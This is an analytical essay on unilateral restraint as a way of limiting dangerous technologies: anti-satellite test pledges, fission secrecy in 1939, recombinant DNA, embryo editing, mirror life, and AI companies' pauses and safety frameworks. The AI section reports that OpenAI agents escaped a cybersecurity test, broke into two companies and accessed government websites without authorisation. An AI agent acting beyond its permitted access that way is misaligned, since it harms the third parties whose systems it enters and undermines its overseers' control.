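In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a ground-launched missile. According to the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*, American trackers counted more than 1,500 pieces of debris that day, and the seven people on the International Space Station took shelter in their capsules. On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer carry out such tests. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2022) called on other countries to make the same commitment and help establish it as an international norm.

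The promise covers only tests in which a missile launched from the Earth destroys a satellite. The Secure World Foundation's *Focus Issue* notes that the United States may still develop such missiles and use them in a war. The United States also continues to test similar technology against ballistic missiles. Satellites follow predictable paths, which makes them easier to hit than missiles, so the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that a country can be confident in its weapon without destroying anything in orbit. A military planner might still find it hard to trust a weapon nobody has fully tested, but the United States depends heavily on satellites and had not destroyed one with a missile since 2008.

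Compliance with the U.S. commitment not to conduct destructive anti-satellite tests is easy to check, because such a test leaves debris that other countries can track for years. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) reported that the State Department called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties". A Chinese test in 2007 produced more than 3,500 trackable pieces, and over 2,500 of them were still in orbit 18 years later.

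In May 2022, Canada joined the United States in pledging not to conduct destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile tests, followed by New Zealand in July, Japan and Germany in September, and Britain and South Korea in October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). In December 2022, the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to make the same commitment. By January 2025, 37 countries had followed the United States.

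However, only four countries have destroyed a satellite with a missile, and the other three have not joined. China and Russia were among the nine countries that voted against the resolution, and India abstained. Nearly all the restraint therefore comes from countries that had never carried out such a test.

Sooi (2023), in *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests*, studied official statements and interviewed diplomats to find out why. Opponents said that states should start with a legally binding treaty, that the resolution was too narrow, and that the United States had acted only after doing its own tests. Some suspected that it wanted to restrict others' weapons while keeping its missile defences, which can also hit satellites. Rivalry with the United States sometimes mattered more than the content of the resolution. Many developing countries that voted in favour have made no pledge,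 partly because they lack the technical and legal expertise to judge what a pledge would commit them to.

Russia and China have long preferred a different promise, not to be the first to place weapons in space. Russia made this pledge in 2004, and 37 countries had made the same pledge by October 2025, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Multilateral Space Security Initiatives* (2023). The Soviet Union had already put more than a dozen weapons in orbit between 1963 and 1982, and evidence suggests that Russia may have tested more since 2017. The Lowy Institute's article concludes that each side offers binding rules only where it would give up little that it values.

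There is little sign yet that the American pledge has changed its rivals' behavior. The Federation of American Scientists' August 2026 account mentions no destructive test after Russia's in 2021. But eleven years passed between the American test of 2008 and the next one, by India, when no such pledge was in force, so a five-year gap could easily be a coincidence.

By late 2026 the pledge seemed neglected. In July the United States presented seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space to a UN working group, and none of them mentioned the pledge. Congress has never made it law, so any president can drop it. On 14 September Troy Meink, the secretary of the air force, said that the United States had weapons in orbit. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026) described this as the first official acknowledgement. In December, Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese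 space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026) reported a new phase of military rivalry in orbit. The pledge doesn't cover weapons based in space, so none of this necessarily breaks it. But a weapon in orbit that smashed a satellite would leave the same kind of debris as a missile from the ground.

An older episode shows how one side's restraint can win support inside the other's political system. In 1983 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing anti-satellite weapons as long as other countries also refrained. In 1985 the US Congress, over the Reagan administration's objections, barred American tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union did not resume testing.

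### Why the outcomes differed

These four cases are famous examples, not a complete list or a random sample, so they can't show how often restraint succeeds. Choosing different cases could give a gloomier picture. In August 1985, for instance, Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to join him. The Americans kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests after 18 months. The four cases are more useful for comparing the conditions under which states held back.

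| Case | Could rivals see compliance? | Military value of what states gave up | Response of the main rivals | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear tests, 1958** | Yes in the air; often not underground | High | The United States and Britain joined after seven months; the Soviet Union broke the moratorium in 1961 | 1963, but not for underground tests |
| **Biological weapons, 1969** | Hardly at all | Low for a nuclear power | The Soviet Union signed a treaty and secretly expanded its programme | 1972, without inspections |
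| **Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991** | Only in part | Low after the Cold War | The Soviet Union announced similar steps within eight days | None |
| **Anti-satellite tests, 2022** | Yes | Low | Russia, China and India stayed out | None so far |

Visibility seems to matter more after a rival has agreed to restraint than in getting it to agree. It isn't enough to make rivals join, since the anti-satellite pledge is the easiest of the four to check and the three rivals that matter most have refused it. It isn't always necessary either, since the Soviet Union matched the withdrawals of 1991 although neither side could count the other's warheads. But the Soviet Union could not break the test moratorium without the whole world knowing, and when it did, it soon faced American tests and public anger over fallout. It broke the Biological Weapons Convention for nearly two decades without facing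 any comparable response.

States found it easiest to give up a weapon or a test first when they no longer needed it, as in 1969, 1991 and 2022. But they might have stopped before long anyway, so their restraint probably changed less than it seemed to. The test moratorium required the largest sacrifice, and it was the one that collapsed.

Treaties followed the first moves of 1958 and 1969 within about five years, but both times governments avoided the problem they could not solve, leaving underground tests out of the first treaty and inspections out of the second. The nuclear powers largely kept to the ban on tests in the air, where cheating would have been obvious, while the Soviet Union cheated on the biological weapons ban from the start.

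## What followed when researchers withheld findings or stopped experiments?

A government that gives up a weapon can order its own laboratories to stop, but scientists who think a line of research is dangerous usually have to persuade colleagues elsewhere to stop. Some of those colleagues are trying to make the same discovery first.

### Nuclear fission

Leo Szilard wanted secrecy long before anyone knew how to produce a nuclear chain reaction. According to the historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), he proposed in 1935 that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Britain's leading physicists thought his chain reaction would not work. They also suspected him of wanting to make money because he had patented the idea, though he had done so to control its use.

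At the end of 1938, scientists discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus in two. If each split released enough neutrons, a chain reaction would be possible. Szilard, by then in New York, told Enrico Fermi at Columbia University that secrecy was needed, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was also working on fission. He suggested that physicists might have to stop publishing, and promised to send a cable if his colleagues agreed. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission research but didn't mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French assumed Szilard had given up the idea. In March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

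The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then urged them to delay publication, and they asked the journal to hold the papers back. Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would still exchange results. This was a conditional pledge, which takes effect only if enough others make and keep it. Its supporters included two prominent British physicists, a group in Washington, and John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important American physics paper.

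Joliot's group refused, replying that the plan was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported on the Washington group's research. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official history of the bomb project, the physicist Henry Smyth (1945) gives a similar reason, that one letter had gone to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. Weart found several other reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and the French found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to a pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also doubted that privately circulated papers would stay out of Germany.

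The pledge failed even though only two groups were doing this particular experiment. As with the unilateralist's curse, one group's decision to publish was enough to defeat it. The Columbia papers appeared in April. Later that month the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, and two pairs of German physicists wrote to government ministries about the possible uses of fission.

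The war made secrecy much easier to agree on. In October 1939 Joliot's group deposited its ideas for a reactor in a sealed envelope at the French Academy of Sciences instead of publishing them. In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control publication in American scientific journals. When editors were unsure about a paper on fission, they sent it to Breit, who usually circulated it to a small panel and then told the editors whether to print it. The arrangement was voluntary, and Smyth judged it very successful. TIME reported that so little new research remained open to publication that the *Physical Review* came out once a month instead of twice, though this was partly because physicists had left for war work.

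Researchers could keep their claim to a discovery by submitting a paper and having the journal delay publication. In February 1940 the *Physical Review* acknowledged receiving a paper by Szilard on a chain reaction in uranium and carbon, which it then held back (Tate, 1940). In 1946 the army wanted to release withheld research wherever this was safe (APS News, 2024). That year the journal published a paper on the discovery of plutonium that it had received in January 1941.

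The secrecy didn't stop others from having the same ideas. According to Weart, groups in America, France, Germany and the Soviet Union each worked out, without publishing, that a reactor was possible with a suitable moderator, a material that slows neutrons. In May 1940 Louis Turner at Princeton wrote a paper suggesting that reactors could produce a new element that would itself undergo fission, and agreed to withhold the paper. In July the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested a very similar idea to the German army. The silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov. In 1942 he noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and urged Stalin to start a bomb project.

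The best-known claim for the secrecy is that it kept German physicists from discovering their mistake about graphite, a cheap form of carbon. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his colleague Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs few enough neutrons to serve as a moderator. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but the senior physicist George Pegram sided with Szilard. Early in 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured a much higher absorption, probably because his graphite was impure. The German project then relied on heavy water, which was scarce and came from a single plant in Norway.

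The historian Mark Walker disputes this. He argues that German army officials had evidence that purer graphite might work but chose heavy water because they expected it to be cheaper. In 1942 they also decided against an all-out effort to build a bomb, since they didn't think it would be ready in time to affect the war. The secrecy may have delayed a German reactor, but it was probably not the main reason Hitler never had a bomb.

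### Cryptography in 2026

AI companies faced a similar choice in late 2026. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography, the mathematics that protects online banking and private messages. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

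Unlike the physicists of 1939, the companies could recommend a defence, which was to switch to the newer "post-quantum" standards. These rest on different mathematics and don't have the same weaknesses. On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting systems in current use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). One of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to switch to the newer standards faster. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

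The companies couldn't get others to switch without revealing that something was wrong. Szilard faces the same problem in Bostrom's "easy nukes" story. Announcing that weaknesses exist while withholding the method is a reasonable compromise, but other researchers still learn that there is something to find.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling officials since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress. The administration apparently wanted more than discretion and asked them to pause the work, partly for fear that China would steal it. According to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, all three companies paused, Anthropic in October and Google in November. The NSA was also considering whether to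 require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and a first look at any significant code-breaking result. On 8 December, the journalist Maura Barrett reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026) that the agency disputed accounts that it had asked for a pause. The companies' own statement did not mention a pause.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of AI laboratories, so slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. People trust a cryptographic system because it has survived determined attempts to break it, and a pause interrupts those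 attempts. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without such a financial interest would agree with her.

The timing supports her. Geo News cites estimates that Chinese AI models are 90 days behind American ones, and a source who said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. If the gap is the same in cryptography, Chinese researchers could find the same weaknesses before even Anthropic and OpenAI have replaced their systems.

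Unlike withholding findings, however, pausing research leaves no discovery to steal. The case for pausing is stronger for research into attacks on the older systems. Officials have already advised replacing those systems, so another attack would teach defenders little and might help a thief a great deal. The case is weaker for research that tests the new standards, because everyone will want to know about a flaw before the whole internet depends on them.

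### Recombinant DNA

Biologists have more often tried to stop experiments than to hide results. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack warned him that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. His unilateral caution might have achieved little. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed a much easier way to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, and many laboratories could soon do the experiment Berg had postponed.

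In a July 1974 letter in *Science*, Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, university laboratories around the world complied.

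The pause was meant to be temporary. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the risk of each experiment, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, but that the most dangerous experiments should remain off limits. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's largest funder of biomedical research, turned these principles into detailed rules for the scientists it funded.

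Scientists who broke the rules could now lose federal funding. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients in Italy and Israel with recombinant DNA without his university's approval. He lost several federal grants. The rules didn't bind private companies, although most said they would follow them. In 1978 a Harvard team racing to make human insulin in bacteria had to work in a high-security British laboratory because of the American restrictions. Genentech, a company that Boyer had co-founded, won the race using a gene its partners had assembled from chemicals, a method the rules did not cover.

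The accidents that Berg's group feared never happened, and the NIH gradually relaxed its rules. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret it. The case is good evidence that scientists can stop work together, but not that stopping prevented a disaster. The pause also didn't restrain the Soviet Union, which sent scientists to Asilomar but went on to engineer antibiotic-resistant bacteria in a secret weapons programme. Berg's group had asked everyone to put off such experiments.

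### Editing human embryos

Germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos in a way that descendants can inherit. CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made it much easier after 2012. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said that it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until the safety problems had been solved and there was broad agreement in society.

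In November 2018, news broke that He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, had created gene-edited babies despite calls for restraint. He had edited a gene in human embryos in the hope of making the children resistant to HIV, although doctors already had safer ways to protect them from infection. Twin girls had been born, and a third child followed in 2019. Several American scientists had known of his plans. Some objected, but none warned the public, and there was no obvious body to tell.

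There were few ways to enforce the norm. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited what He Jiankui did but carried no serious penalty, and Chinese investigators concluded that he had raised the money himself, evaded supervision and forged an ethics approval. Journals could refuse to publish his results, but he announced them on YouTube. The summit's conditions were also somewhat open to interpretation, and He claimed his work met ethical standards.

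A court later sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and in 2021 China made it a specific crime to implant edited embryos. In the United States, Congress has prevented the drug regulator from considering trials that involve implanting such embryos since 2015. No further births are publicly known, so the norm seems to have recovered from the violation. But commercial interest is growing. In 2025, several American start-ups announced plans to develop germline editing, and three scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium.

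### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins and DNA from only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could then spread widely and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

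"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" estimated that building a mirror cell would take at least a decade. It recommended that nobody try, and that funders not support the work, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. Some of the scientists involved were giving up their own plans. Kate Adamala, a lead author, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

By 2026 scientists had discussed the warning at several international meetings, but no treaty dealt specifically with mirror life. Nobody was known to have built a mirror cell. The main disagreement is about where research towards one should stop. Single mirror molecules could make useful drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly, and the 2024 warning did not oppose them. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that assembles proteins, would make such drugs easier to produce but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.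 Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, has argued against restricting this research over such a distant danger. AI has greatly sped up other kinds of research, so the danger may be closer than it looked in 2024.

### Why some norms held

| Case | Who could do the work | Who could enforce restraint | Gain from going ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fission, 1939** | Two groups | Nobody across borders | Credit, and money for nuclear power | One group published |
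| **Fission, 1940** | Mostly laboratories in countries at war or preparing for it | American journals, later the army | Small, since journals recorded priority | American papers stayed unpublished |
| **Recombinant DNA, 1974** | A fairly small number of laboratories | Funders, from 1976 | Small at first | The pause held until Asilomar |
| **Germline editing, 2018** | Many laboratories and clinics | Chinese authorities, after the fact | Fame and possible business | One scientist broke the norm |
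| **Mirror life, 2024** | Nobody yet | Funders | Small so far | No known mirror cell |

An agreement is easier to reach when few laboratories are capable of the work, but 1939 shows that even two may fail to agree if one has a strong reason to go ahead. The American physicists had more success in 1940, when the journals protected their claims to discovery and they could see that their colleagues were also holding back. Funders and journals have power over most scientists, who need both, but much less over someone like He, who had his own money and could announce his results without a journal.

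Acting early helps mainly because the private gains are still small. Berg's letter appeared about a year after Cohen and Boyer's method and nearly two years before the founding of Genentech. If the biologists had waited until 1978, they would have been asking companies to stop work in the middle of a race to make a valuable drug. The mirror-life scientists acted even earlier, before anyone had a product or a career that depended on a mirror cell. But early warnings come when the evidence is weakest, so they may restrict useful work unnecessarily.

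### When others can make the same discovery

These advantages help less with keeping a discovery secret, because someone who has never heard of an agreement can still make the discovery. Suppose ten other groups each have a constant, independent chance of making it, and each would take ten years on average. The first of them will make it after about one year on average. Withholding the discovery is then most useful if a defence will be ready within that year.

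The time can be much shorter if others know that a discovery is possible. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes a group of young physicists in Pennsylvania who held seminars after the war on reactors and the detonation of atomic bombs. None was an expert, and the youngest was 22. They worked from the open pre-war literature and Smyth's history, which the government released three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. They were still far from building a bomb, which requires scarce materials and huge factories. A mathematical discovery needs no factory, so keeping the idea secret is nearly the only way to delay others. Anthropic's and OpenAI's separate findings suggest that companies with similar models can reach such discoveries within months of each other, though they don't show how long a laboratory with weaker models would need.

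A norm against an experiment can survive a violation, but a secret is lost for good once a group publishes it. He Jiankui's experiment harmed the norm against germline editing, but other scientists still had to decide whether to follow him, and governments had time to make that harder. Mirror life combines the two problems. Each laboratory would have to choose to build a mirror bacterium, so funders and governments have many chances to prevent it, but if a single bacterium escaped and spread, a stricter rule afterwards would not help.

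## What have AI companies' own delays and pledges achieved?

Funders and journals backed biologists' norms. The leading AI companies pay for their own research and decide what to publish, so their restraint has depended mainly on promises that they wrote themselves and that only they interpret.

### How the promises came to depend on rivals

OpenAI made one of the earliest promises in its 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI has never invoked this promise, and the company itself judges which rivals share its values.

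Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of capability and the safeguards that each level required. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, the company promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". This pledge hardly depended on what others did. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely.

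Other companies soon copied the idea. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below limits each company would set for itself. The spread of one company's rules to its main competitors within eight months is probably the best evidence for Amodei's "Race to the Top".

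The rules had some effect on what companies did. In 2024 Anthropic's staff spent almost a week checking whether a new model needed stronger safeguards, decided that it didn't, and released it slightly late. When the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it tightened its security and added filters to block help with biological weapons, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the next level in its framework. But as far as outsiders know, no company before 2026 stopped training a model because its framework required it to.

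AI companies also added exceptions to their pledges based on what competitors did. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar clauses in 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It now separates the safeguards it will adopt regardless of what others do from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt.

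| Company | Date of clause | How rivals' conduct matters | Operative words |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | April 2025 | It may loosen its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | "we may adjust our requirements" |
| **Google DeepMind** | 2025 | It may not adopt some protections unless others do | "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" |
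| **Anthropic** | February 2026 | It will hold back in the face of serious risk only while it has a significant lead | "delay AI development and deployment as needed" |

OpenAI's clause allows a change only if it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI announces it publicly, and OpenAI's safeguards remain stronger than the rival's. The last condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but one reckless company could still lower everyone else's standards to just above its own.

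The reasoning behind these clauses applies better to some dangers than others. If a rival offers everyone a model that can help design a pathogen, attackers will use that model, and another company's filters will protect hardly anybody. But if the danger is that a company loses control of its own AI, a rival's recklessness doesn't make that danger small. If two developers each run an independent 10 per cent risk of losing control, either can remove nearly half of the total risk by stopping.

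OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses also differ from a conditional pledge like the one the physicists proposed in 1939, because they let a company do less if its rivals are careless without committing it to do more if its rivals agree to do the same. Anthropic's version better reflects how a race works, because its obligation ends once a rival catches up and Anthropic can no longer delay the frontier. However, Anthropic itself decides whether its lead is significant.

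### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay inside a cybersecurity test reached the open internet and broke into at least two companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training. In August, OpenAI also slowed work on its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026).

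OpenAI confirmed both reasons on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It said it was securing its research environments, expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning, and doing more research on alignment, or getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend. The pause covered only some of its training, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

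In September OpenAI paused training, its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The company had disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reported that the pause applied to the company's most advanced models, and that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". On 28 September OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

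OpenAI's written framework probably contributed to the August slowdown. It requires safeguards for a model with Critical capabilities during development, not only before release, and OpenAI cited that threshold. But the company also had commercial reasons to stop and repair its agents, because few customers want software that breaks into other people's computers.

These pauses were unilateral, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost its place near the front because of them. By November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked an OpenAI model second in its index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. This is evidence only about pauses of a few weeks to fix a known fault. A company that stopped until somebody solved alignment would be in a very different position.

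There is also little sign that OpenAI was responding to a competitor. It attributed the second pause to what its own agents had done, although less than two weeks earlier, in mid-September, Amodei had used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to call for slower progress. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer SpaceX, both welcomed that proposal, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

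### Anthropic's steps in November

On 30 November, in the second part of his essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. He said the company had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved and, as an experiment, would wait 14 days after developing a new frontier model before using it for research on more powerful ones.

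Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic was not reacting to an incident. Amodei wrote that the company wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. According to Rojas, the more than 100 employees Anthropic moved to safety work came from the teams that do most to advance the frontier of AI, including pretraining and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts).

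In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". He adds that these companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, Anthropic was prepared to use up about half of a typical lead over its American rivals, but at most a quarter of the lead over China.

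The pause on general releases may have been a smaller sacrifice than it seems. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 only three weeks earlier, and it was already in first place. The Soviet Union similarly halted nuclear testing in 1958 just after completing a series of tests.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend the time and computing power on the later stages of training, as it would have anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would expose such a trick. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, who could probably settle the matter if Anthropic let them publish what they see.

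### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

The AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan used for the race between three labs, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that Anthropic's pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The delay shrinks because Anthropic postponed one training run, not its research. During the six weeks, its staff and existing models can run experiments, improve training methods and build better tools. Pretraining will use what they learn when it starts in January. The company therefore loses mainly the help its researchers would have had from the new model if it had arrived six weeks earlier.

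This loss can be small. If the new model would make research 6 per cent faster than the existing models do, going without it for 42 days loses 6 per cent of 42 days' progress, or about two and a half days. The 6 per cent is only an illustration, but the loss would reach the full six weeks only if nearly all progress stopped without the new model.

The 14-day wait works differently because it can apply repeatedly. If researchers must always use AI that is two weeks out of date, each improvement arrives a little later, which delays the next one too. The effect grows as AI does more of the research. The estimates below assume that Anthropic's experiment becomes a lasting rule.

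| Step | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait throughout the takeoff period | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait throughout the takeoff period | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |

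The last figure comes from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation. They explain that even a 60-day wait does so little because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

In September, Amodei wrote that pacing could greatly reduce the risk if it gave "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrived. The steps Anthropic has taken on its own would add a few weeks at best.

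The stated purpose of the pretraining delay was to improve security and alignment, so how much it slows AI is only one measure of its value. If a competitor or a foreign government would otherwise have stolen the new model, better security could matter much more than the two or three days gained. At the rate in Gan's baseline, two or three more days of safety research would by themselves lower later hazard by less than 1 per cent. Moving 100 people to safety work could matter more, because it speeds up that work for as long as they stay.

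### Racing while warning

Twelve days before Amodei's announcement, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). It accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed to the promise Anthropic had dropped in February. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers included safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, so they presumably disagreed about what Anthropic should do instead.

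There is good evidence that Anthropic is progressing quickly. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated in the autumn that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, although it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI was responsible for around 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this as a sign that AI could replace human AI researchers in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

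Amodei had defended Anthropic's record in October, before the statement appeared. He pointed out that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control, according to *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026). His November essay answers the charge more directly, though it doesn't address the signers in particular. He wrote that the "Race to the Top" means setting an example for competitors, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

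In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a company which leads in capability gives others a reason to race to superintelligence as well as a reason to copy its safety practices. This is a bad exchange if those practices are still far from adequate. He also notes Amodei's admission that setting an example works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could set an example from second place and speed up the field less.

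The history of the frameworks partly supports both men. Competitors copied Anthropic's rules on safeguards, but Anthropic wrote an exception for cases where rivals act recklessly six months before OpenAI published a similar one. OpenAI may have reached the idea independently, but companies that look to the most careful developer for good practices can also copy its exceptions.

### Would a complete stop achieve more?

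Anthropic has never tried the strongest form of unilateral caution, which would be to stop developing more powerful models. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He mentions AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, and he believes that safe AI is possible, but says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, but it has no stated threshold, and nobody outside the company can tell when it applies.

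One commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated the case against stopping with hypothetical numbers. If things have an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, but only a 60 per cent chance when somebody else does, then stopping alone looks like a bad bet because it lowers the chance by 20 percentage points.

This assumes that Anthropic will certainly be first if it carries on, and that nobody will follow if it stops. Suppose instead that stopping might cause a general slowdown, which would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95 per cent. If Anthropic would otherwise be sure to win, stopping is worthwhile only when the chance of a general slowdown is above 57 per cent. If three companies are equally likely to win, carrying on gives a 67 per cent chance of a good outcome, and stopping is worthwhile when the chance of a general slowdown is above 19 per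 cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument against stopping is strongest for a company with a secure lead, and Amodei says that such leads are rare.

A company with a lead of a few months would probably lose it by stopping for half a year, but OpenAI's experience suggests that a stop of a few weeks would not have that effect.

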